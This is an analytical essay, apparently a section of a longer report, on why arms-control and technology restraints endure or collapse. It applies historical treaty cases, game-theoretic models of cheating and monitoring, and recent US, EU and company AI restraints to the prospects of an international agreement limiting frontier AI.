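President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969, before negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable as weapons, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The convention therefore required the United States to give up almost nothing it still wanted.

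In the early 1970s, however, prominent scientists persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce much better biological weapons. The government set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes to develop them, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors eventually exposed the secret programme, as Wasil and colleagues note. The convention has no inspectors, who might have found it earlier.

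The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same rules, the same lack of inspections and the same moral objections to spreading disease, so none of these can explain why only the United States complied. A difference in how much they valued the weapons can explain it, but so might the American free press and Congress, which would have made such a large secret programme hard to run. It is also partly circular to infer that Soviet leaders highly valued the weapons from the fact that they built them, although the scientists' lobbying is separate evidence.

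*The Irreversibility Paradox* names the Biological Weapons Convention as the only one of its six cases that is still in force and working relatively well. That verdict is generous, since the Soviet Union violated the convention from the beginning. Members are also supposed to report on their biological defence laboratories every year, but only 98 of 185 did so in 2022, the most on record at the time. The paper links American compliance to a lack of interest in a large biological weapons programme. Advances in genetic engineering could make the weapons more attractive again.

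Chemical weapons fit the hypothesis less well. CNAS argues that gas is useful in war because even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which makes them slower and less accurate. Yet members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Most armies could rely on other weapons and expected an enemy to retaliate with gas. Syria's government did not face that threat when it used gas in its civil war, because the rebels had little ability to respond with gas.

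### When the cost rises after signing

A government can also give up little when it joins an agreement but much more by staying in it later. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012. None of them then expected a large land war soon. Russia, which never joined, invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a huge scale.

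In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, saying that military threats had increased significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Those four countries and Finland were out by 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to make new mines. By November 2026 Poland and Finland planned to make millions of them, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

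The military value that these five governments placed on mines had changed. The humanitarian case against mines had not weakened. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The treaty's text was also the same, and it still had more than 160 members. Leaving was not the only possible response, however. Norway, one of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, stayed in the treaty.

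The exit rules may have hurried the others into leaving. A country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war is over, so a government that fears invasion has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing. Abramson notes that the other members rejected this because the treaty does not allow suspension.

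The treaty still has 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. But the countries with the strongest military reasons to keep mines mostly stayed out from the start. The United States, for example, said it needed them to defend South Korea. Most of the countries that joined expected to manage without mines, and the ban came under strain when some of them no longer expected to.

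The same thing could happen to an AI agreement signed early, while the most dangerous systems were still out of reach. Governments might give up little in the first years, but they would give up more as better chips and methods brought those systems closer, even if the text stayed the same.

### Costly restraints that lasted

The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from countries that could have built nuclear weapons and did not. South Korea has an advanced nuclear industry and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. The benefit it was giving up rose sharply when North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and polls have since found majorities of South Koreans in favour of having their own. Twenty years after that test, South Korea has still not built one. Neither has Japan, which is also within range of North Korean missiles.

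American protection explains much of this, because it partly substitutes for a country having its own bomb. A South Korean government that left the treaty would risk losing that protection and much of its trade, while Finland and Poland left the landmine ban with few diplomatic consequences. The hypothesis therefore works better if it concerns what a country would gain by leaving, minus what it would lose. That version is harder to disprove, though, because anyone can explain a lasting agreement by assuming that its members had a lot to lose by leaving.

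South Korea's example is also difficult to apply to AI, because its restraint depends on a much stronger ally that can protect and punish it. An AI agreement would have to restrain the United States and China, and neither has such an ally.

Researchers have looked for costly restraint outside treaties as well. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on three of them:

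- geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet
- nuclear power
- human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Those benefits would be spread across the world, so no government is giving up trillions of dollars that it could have kept for itself. A country that acted alone would also pay for the project and take the blame for any drought that followed. Similarly, officials and ethics boards decide whether to allow human challenge trials, but most of the benefit of a faster vaccine would go to other people. In AI, the company or state that builds a system first can keep much of the gain, so it has a stronger reason to go ahead.

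Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that states have delayed or abandoned many strategically promising technologies whose development seemed inevitable at the time. Its author, Maas, has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. It is hard to tell restraint from lack of interest. A government may drop a project because it is dangerous, because it costs too much or because a rival technology works better, and it may publicly cite the danger when the real reason was one of the other two. The list weakens the claim that states always build whatever they can, but it cannot yet show how often they give up something they badly want.

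### Other explanations

Easy verification does not seem to explain why some agreements lasted, since those without inspectors have tended to outlive those with them. The INF Treaty, START I and the CFE Treaty had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed, and all three have ended. The bans on weather warfare and biological weapons have no inspectors and remain in force. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear agreements since 1945 that required verification: the CFE Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is still in force.

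This does not mean that inspections make treaties fail sooner. Governments insist on inspections when they have a lot to lose, much as doctors order more tests for sicker patients.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that agreements are easier to achieve when fewer countries must take part. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that an agreement is harder to hold together if one country's defection gives others a reason to defect. Yet six of the seven weapons caps that ended began as two-party treaties, while the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, are still in force. We cannot use these cases to separate the effect of the number of parties from the effect of how much they gave up, because the superpowers tended to use two-party treaties for the weapons they valued most.

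**Moral revulsion.** Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the nuclear powers have kept them, while most countries have given up gas. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from this comparison that horror seems to make countries give up a weapon mainly when it isn't especially valuable. Revulsion may still have made the difference for chemical weapons, which had real but limited military uses.

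Support from a great power seems to matter most where that power can put pressure on other countries, as the United States did with its non-nuclear allies. The landmine ban went 26 years without a withdrawal even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Both superpowers backed the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union was its worst violator.

Fear of retaliation could explain why states sometimes hold back even from effective weapons. Lamberth and Scharre describe a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, and Morrow concluded that unilateral restraint is rare. However, the study covers conduct during wars, when each side can see what the other is doing and respond within days. A state can't respond to a secret peacetime programme until it finds out about it.

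CNAS reviews two attempts to weigh several of these explanations together. Sean Watts identifies six characteristics that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, and Rebecca Crootof identifies eight conditions for a successful ban. Both regard a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Their agreement is some evidence that effectiveness matters, but they worked from overlapping histories and knew the outcomes when they judged how effective each weapon was. Neither can estimate how much longer a ban would last if the weapon were half as useful.

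### What so few cases can support

The long lives of the Antarctic, seabed and weather warfare bans provide almost no evidence about how long the United States and China would keep a limit on advanced AI. This is another reason to start from the failure rate of the weapons caps, about 5 percent a year, when estimating how long such a limit would last.

The cases in which states gave up a lot are few and not independent, so they do not establish that every such agreement fails. Even among these, the naval treaty held for 13 years, and the INF Treaty held for about 20 before Russia first tested a missile the treaty banned. An AI agreement that lasted two decades could be enough if researchers learned to align advanced systems in that time.

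Negotiators could also ask governments to give up less by banning less. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that proposals for AI arms control often concentrate on specific, well-defined capabilities, as the laser ban did. A narrow ban would probably last longer. But the laser ban left armies free to do nearly everything else with lasers, and an AI agreement that left developers equally free could last indefinitely without preventing anyone from building a dangerously misaligned system. A more useful substitute would be AI that delivered most of the medical, commercial and military benefits without the danger. Governments would then give up much less by renouncing the rest.

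## What formal models say about when restraint holds

The agreements that lasted differed from those that failed in several ways at once, so history alone cannot show which differences mattered. In a formal model, a researcher writes down what each government gains from each choice and then changes one condition at a time. The conclusions can be no more accurate than the gains the researcher assumed.

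### Restraint as a repeated choice

Suppose two rivals decide every year whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A single year of this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each rival does better by racing no matter what the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

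Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose both governments follow a rule called Grim, under which each holds back until someone races and then races forever. A government that values next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's gets 3/(1 − δ) by always holding back. By cheating it gets 5 this year and 1 a year afterwards, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

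The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is how much more a government gains from a year of cheating undisturbed than from a year of racing. A government might have a low δ because it is impatient, or because it expects the agreement to end soon anyway.

Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. When cheating stays hidden for *k* years, restraint can hold only if δ^k is at least 1/2. A government with a δ of 0.9 would be deterred from cheating if its rival needed six years to find out, but not if it needed seven. Most of the secret nuclear programmes stayed hidden longer than that.

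### When one defection can end the game

Grim works only if the victim can still retaliate. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a large enough lead in AI might give its owner a lasting and decisive advantage. Suppose cheating has probability *q* of winning permanent dominance worth 10 a year, and otherwise leads to a race worth 1 a year. To a very patient government, cheating is worth 10*q* + (1 − *q*) a year, and holding back is worth 3. Restraint holds only if *q* is at most 2/9, or about 22 percent. If success were certain, restraint would fail at every value of δ, and patience would make cheating more attractive, because a patient government puts more weight on a permanent prize.

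The main reply is that a government gains nothing by winning the race if it then loses control of its AI. Suppose cheating is certain to produce the most powerful system, but that system has a probability *p* of escaping control. If the government values losing control at 0, it holds back only if 10(1 − *p*) is at most 3, which requires *p* to be at least 70 percent. If it values losing control as a loss of 20 a year, it holds back once *p* reaches about 23 percent.

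This reply applies strongly to a government that believes the danger is high, but the governments least worried about misaligned AI would be the most tempted to cheat. Alignment research could increase the temptation by lowering governments' estimates of the danger. With the catastrophe valued at −20, a government whose estimate fell from 30 to 15 percent would switch from holding back to cheating. A breach would be less dangerous by then, but it would still be far from safe.

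### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why governments often refuse the inspections that would expose cheating. Inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement.

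Suppose a government gains 3 by cheating undetected and loses 2 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors then need at least a 60 percent chance of catching it to deter cheating. But inspections also reveal information that would help the inspecting country attack. Suppose that country gets 4 from keeping the agreement and 2 from attacking a rival that admits no inspectors, and that every 10 percentage points of detection add 0.4 to the value of attacking. Attacking becomes the better choice above 50 percent detection, so no level of inspection prevents both cheating and attack. If inspections revealed half as much useful information, any detection rate of 60 percent or more would prevent both.

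Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections gave away nothing, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a country would learn of a breach at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This partly answers the winner-takes-all objection, but the country that expects to win the race also needs a reason to sign. In the model its rival can offer concessions, but it is hard to think of one that would match permanent dominance. Daley also expects that such a leader would have no incentive to accept even limited monitoring.

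Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods of history. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to keep Germany weak, and Britain refused them because they might reveal its own weaknesses. The powers limited only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The evidence comes partly from what officials said at the time, which is a better guide to their motives than the outcome. Still, an official who opposes a treaty for other reasons may cite the risk of espionage as an excuse.

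The same AI chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley warns that a monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its compute and where its bottlenecks are. With better analysis tools, the monitor would detect more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same data. A country that feared this would share less, and its rival would then be less certain and likely to demand more access. The dispute over inspections that kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban was partly about how many to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both figures as political judgments about how much doubt to accept.

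### Punishments that members would carry out

Another weakness of Grim is that, after a breach, every member would do better by forgiving it than by racing forever, so a cheater can expect forgiveness. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) therefore looks for punishments that the other members would prefer to carry out.

In one of Barrett's examples, holding back costs a country 4, and each country that holds back gives every country a benefit of 3. If two countries both hold back, each gets 2. If one cheats, the other can demand that the cheater hold back alone for a while. The punisher then gets 3, more than the 2 it would get by forgiving, so the threat is believable. With three countries, full restraint gives each 5, but the two punishers would still get only 3 each. The larger gain from cooperation makes forgiving better for them than punishing, so the group can't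 enforce restraint.

With other numbers, as many as 150 countries can enforce full restraint, but each gives up 149 to end up 1 better off. Barrett concludes that a worldwide agreement can be self-enforcing only when the total gain from it is small. This looks more hopeful for an AI pact between two leading powers than for a global one. But the model assumes that each country's restraint adds the same benefit. If one defector could ruin the outcome for everyone, the others would lose little by ending their own restraint, so their threat to do so would be believable in a group of any size, though carrying it out might come too late to help.

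A treaty can also change what its members gain by complying. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) compares the Montreal Protocol on ozone with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol bans trade with non-members in the gases it controls and in products containing them. Members never had to impose this ban, because the threat was enough. Rich members also pay the compliance costs of poorer ones, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

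Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent of it. But it could insist on a generous new limit before agreeing to that period, or miss the target again. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above its target. Barrett grants that the ozone problem was also much easier to solve, since the benefits of a ban far exceeded its cost in every industrial country. Comparing Kyoto with the Montreal Protocol on ozone therefore can't show how much Montreal's threat of trade restrictions achieved.

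### Agreements that can bend

An agreement that serves both parties when they sign it may later stop doing so. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats a limited duration as insurance against this risk. Governments should want a limited duration more when the future is less certain and they are more averse to risk, and less when its drawbacks are greater. Koremenos's earlier model, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, covers uncertainty about how the parties will divide the gains.

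Suppose an agreement between two countries produces a total benefit of 10 a year, and either country would get 2 by leaving. Both expect to get 5, but it turns out that one gets 9 and the other gets 1. If the terms are fixed, the second country leaves and both drop to 2. If they can renegotiate, any division that gives each more than 2 keeps both in the agreement.

An end date can also make an agreement easier to reach. According to *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, states typically bargain over the terms before they face the problem of enforcement. The longer they must live with those terms, the more reason each has to hold out for better ones.

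These models assume that the parties can still bargain later, but the United States and Russia never agreed on a successor to New START. Flexibility also favours some countries over others. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that accepting high exit costs is a concession for a state that expects to grow stronger. If the United States and China each expected to pull ahead in AI, both might want an easy exit.

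Longer notice periods can reassure the other members without ruling out exit. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. An escape clause lets a government break a rule temporarily if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* finds that such clauses make trade agreements more durable. They would be much riskier in an AI agreement, because a country cannot undo a training run the way it can remove a temporary tariff.

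Learning from experience can also make an agreement end sooner. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models agreements that either party can leave at any time. In the model, disputes gradually reveal which party the terms favour. The disadvantaged party leaves once it is convinced that they favour the other, possibly too soon for the common good. Vaguer terms slow this learning and make the agreement last longer, but in an AI agreement they would also make a violation harder to prove.

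### Gan's clock on an AI pause

Gan's model of November 2026 combines the temptation to cheat with the cost of monitoring. A leader and a follower, six months apart, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than the original six-month gap because the follower gets most of its progress by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as it gets closer.

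Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips, while the gap in capability stays the same. A programme started after one year of compliance would catch up with the leader in 8.6 months, and one started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. That catch-up time is the response window, the time the leader has to discover the programme and restart its own.

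Gan gives both countries the same values for the four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value to each country |
|---|---|
| It advances while the other pauses | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, so the chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). Discovery leads to a race worth 1.0. Cheating therefore does not pay if

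3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, which corresponds to only a 32 percent chance of discovery.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by the unrounded figure gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries would no longer agree to continue the pause.

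| Case | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month the pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

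Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6. With monitoring at half the cost, the pause doesn't fail at month 31.8, because too little of the planned 36 months remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart. With monitoring at twice the cost, the pause fails from the first day, because the countries would need more than the 12 months they have at the start. The same happens if the follower has the leader's compute, because it would then catch up in 4.4 months.

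These dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, whose own Plan A has a longer pause. Gan assumed the growth of compute, the cost of monitoring, the 12 months the follower has to answer a breach by the leader, and the risks and costs behind the four values. Gan says no evidence guides how much a country values survival or control. The compute assumption may matter most for policy, because an agreement that also stopped the supply of new chips would keep the window from shrinking.

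The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If what matters is reaching that level first, the follower gains much less by cheating, and timing matters less.

Fear of losing control can discourage retaliation as well as cheating, which weakens the reply to the winner-takes-all objection. Gan also ran the game with the risks from the simulation, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a full pause 2.3 percent. At those risks, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. Safety research slowly makes racing less deadly, and the pause becomes supportable from month 6.1 to month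 10.4.

Deterrence is also a weaker standard than prevention, since a reckless government might cheat at odds that would deter a careful one. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 5 percent at the start of the pause would take about eight times as much monitoring and cost more than four times what the pause is worth to either country.

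### Why the models do not give a yearly rate

Across the models, restraint is easier to sustain when governments detect cheating sooner, gain less from it and can monitor one another without exposing military secrets. The models differ on whether greater danger strengthens or weakens a pause, and on whether an end date preserves an agreement or makes it collapse.

None of the formal models estimates an erosion hazard. Gan notes that month 18.9 is a boundary for the chosen inputs, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. To turn a threshold into a yearly rate, we would need to know how often governments cross it, which the models don't establish. Suppose the United States and China each reconsider an AI agreement every four years, with an independent 10 percent chance of deciding that they would gain by leaving. The agreement would then fail at about 5 percent a year, close to the historical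 rate for weapons caps. With a 2 percent chance the rate would be about 1 percent, and with a 30 percent chance about 16 percent.

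## How restraints on AI have held up so far

No binding international agreement limits frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), so nobody can measure how long such a limit would last. The available evidence comes from weaker restraints: national rules, export controls and companies' promises. None had foreign inspectors, and a single government or company could usually end them alone. They still show how steady the politics of AI has been since 2022. The table includes restraints that survived, but its entries were not chosen by a fixed rule.

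| Restraint | Began | What happened | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on selling advanced chips to China | Oct 2022 | In force, often rewritten | 4 years so far |
| Company commitments to the White House | July 2023 | Outlived the 2023 executive order, partly carried out | At least 2 years |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause if safeguards fell short | Sept 2023 | Dropped in Feb 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
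| US executive order on AI | Oct 2023 | Repealed in Jan 2025 | 15 months |
| US chip licensing for most of the world | Issued Jan 2025 | Next government declined to enforce it | Never enforced |
| US block on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Apr 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 | 3 months |
| Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse | May 2025 | Kept in the Feb 2026 revision | At least 9 months |
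| US order on two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | Withdrawn on 30 June | 18 days |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Due Aug 2026 | Postponed in July 2026 | Never applied |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | 2 Dec 2026 | In force | 3 days so far |

### US rules on AI models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required leading developers to share safety test results and other critical information with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Developers' reporting stopped at once, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that agencies had already finished many of the order's reports and recommendations, which would probably survive. The repeal therefore mainly removed the order's remaining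 constraints on developers, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that industry praised it.

The new administration had promised not to interfere with the industry, but seventeen months after the repeal it imposed a much stricter control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

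Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence agencies in China or Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood the worry to be about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which rival models could also find.

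The department exempted a group of trusted organizations from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and withdrew the whole order four days later. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The withdrawal gave Anthropic its customers back before a planned stock market listing. Competitors had the most to gain while the models were off, although OpenAI was also limiting its newest models to vetted users at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese rivals.

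The episode showed that a government can take a frontier model off the market within hours. But the order restricted access to existing models, not the training of new ones. A Commerce official also told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026), so a single letter could impose or lift the restraint.

A more regular system may be forming. In August, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The framework was still unpublished in October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone was following it.

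### Chip export controls

Export controls restrain American companies to slow China. The October 2022 limits on sales of advanced AI chips have survived a change of president, but their coverage keeps changing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule extending license requirements to most of the world, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, which the chipmaker Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it reversed the decision in July. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The United States tightened its chip limits again just before Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

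Nvidia and its Chinese customers gained each time the export controls were loosened, but it is less clear who gained when they were tightened. Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that the controls moved Chinese capability elsewhere without ending it, since a Chinese manufacturer was soon making advanced processors for a Huawei phone. A phone processor is weak evidence that China could replace the AI chips it had lost. Still, a treaty that worked by limiting chips would need the seller to keep refusing eager customers for years.

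### What companies promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and label AI-generated images. Nine more companies joined over the next year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

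These scores measure published evidence, which can differ from what companies do. A company that guarded its models well but kept its methods secret would score zero on security. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling synthetic images and sound, many because they made no models that produce either.

Compliance varied widely between commitments. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only one disclosed a programme to catch insiders who might steal a model, and only two had arrangements to share non-public safety information with the government. Companies seem to have done best where keeping a promise required little sacrifice, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted. Nobody had set up monitoring, and a single measurement can't show whether compliance was improving or fading.

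Anthropic's safety policy is a clearer case of a restraint that ended as it became more burdensome. In September 2023 the company promised to pause the development or release of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, though not necessarily the same promise. Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that the company had managed the earlier safeguards alone without undue burden, but that the later ones might be impossible without collective action. It also argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead.

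Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the company the freedom to keep up with its rivals. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were milder, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. Since 2024, an escape clause had let it relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same capabilities. Williams and Freund preferred that the company retreat openly rather than make a promise it would not keep.

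Two of the policy's problems could recur in a treaty. Anthropic often found that a model was close to a capability threshold but its tests could not show whether the model had crossed it. The company also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a costly pause. Governments would have the same reason under a treaty with similar triggers.

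Other parts of the policy lasted or grew stronger. Anthropic kept the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, which were meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun requiring frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, a practice that had been voluntary.

### Europe's delay and its new ban

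The EU's AI Act of 2024 set duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The first duties were due to apply in August 2026 and others a year later. Dozens of firms asked for a delay in 2025. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The delay was a milder failure than a repeal because the duties may still take effect, but nothing prevents a second postponement.

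The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people. The ban applies from 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It is too new to judge, and few frontier AI developers lose much by obeying it.

### How far this carries over to a treaty

Eight of the ten restraints in the table took effect. Their time in force adds up to at least eleven years, and four of them ended, or about one for every three years in force. The seven caps on American and Soviet weapons ended at a rate of one for every nineteen years in force. The comparison is rough, because a different list of AI restraints could give a very different figure, and the Commerce Department may never have meant its June order to last.

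Why these restraints ended is more informative than the rate at which they did. A change of president ended the executive order, but the H20 block and the June order both ended under the administration that had imposed them. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, which uses a database of 128 arms control agreements, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues found no significant link between a treaty's design and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. They suspect that domestic politics matters more, but their data can't confirm this, and ratification is about joining a treaty, not staying in it. Still, American AI policy has changed direction twice in two years, which suggests that domestic politics would be a real risk to a treaty on AI.

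These restraints are a poor guide to how a verified treaty would fare. No other country was holding back in return for the United States' order, so the United States did not lose anyone else's restraint by repealing it. A government that left a treaty would risk losing its rival's restraint, and would usually have to give notice. Anthropic dropped its pledge on the grounds that competitors were not bound, and a treaty could remove that reason. Amir doubts that it would, arguing that inspectors cannot examine a model the way they examine a reactor. None of these restraints tests that claim, because none let rivals inspect one another.

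### The argument over pacing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. They did not yet ask for a slowdown.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help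 build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible, since a rich laboratory can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. But the law would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. The plan also follows from the company's reasoning in February: if Anthropic can't be careful unless its competitors are too, it needs a rule that covers them. Williams and Freund had already said that, by its own logic, the company should push harder for regulation.

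Support from the leading companies would probably help such a law survive, but that support could fade once the law became expensive for them. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first talks had taken place by late September, while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails. After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. The White House added that a "Super Intelligence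 Dialogue" would meet by November.

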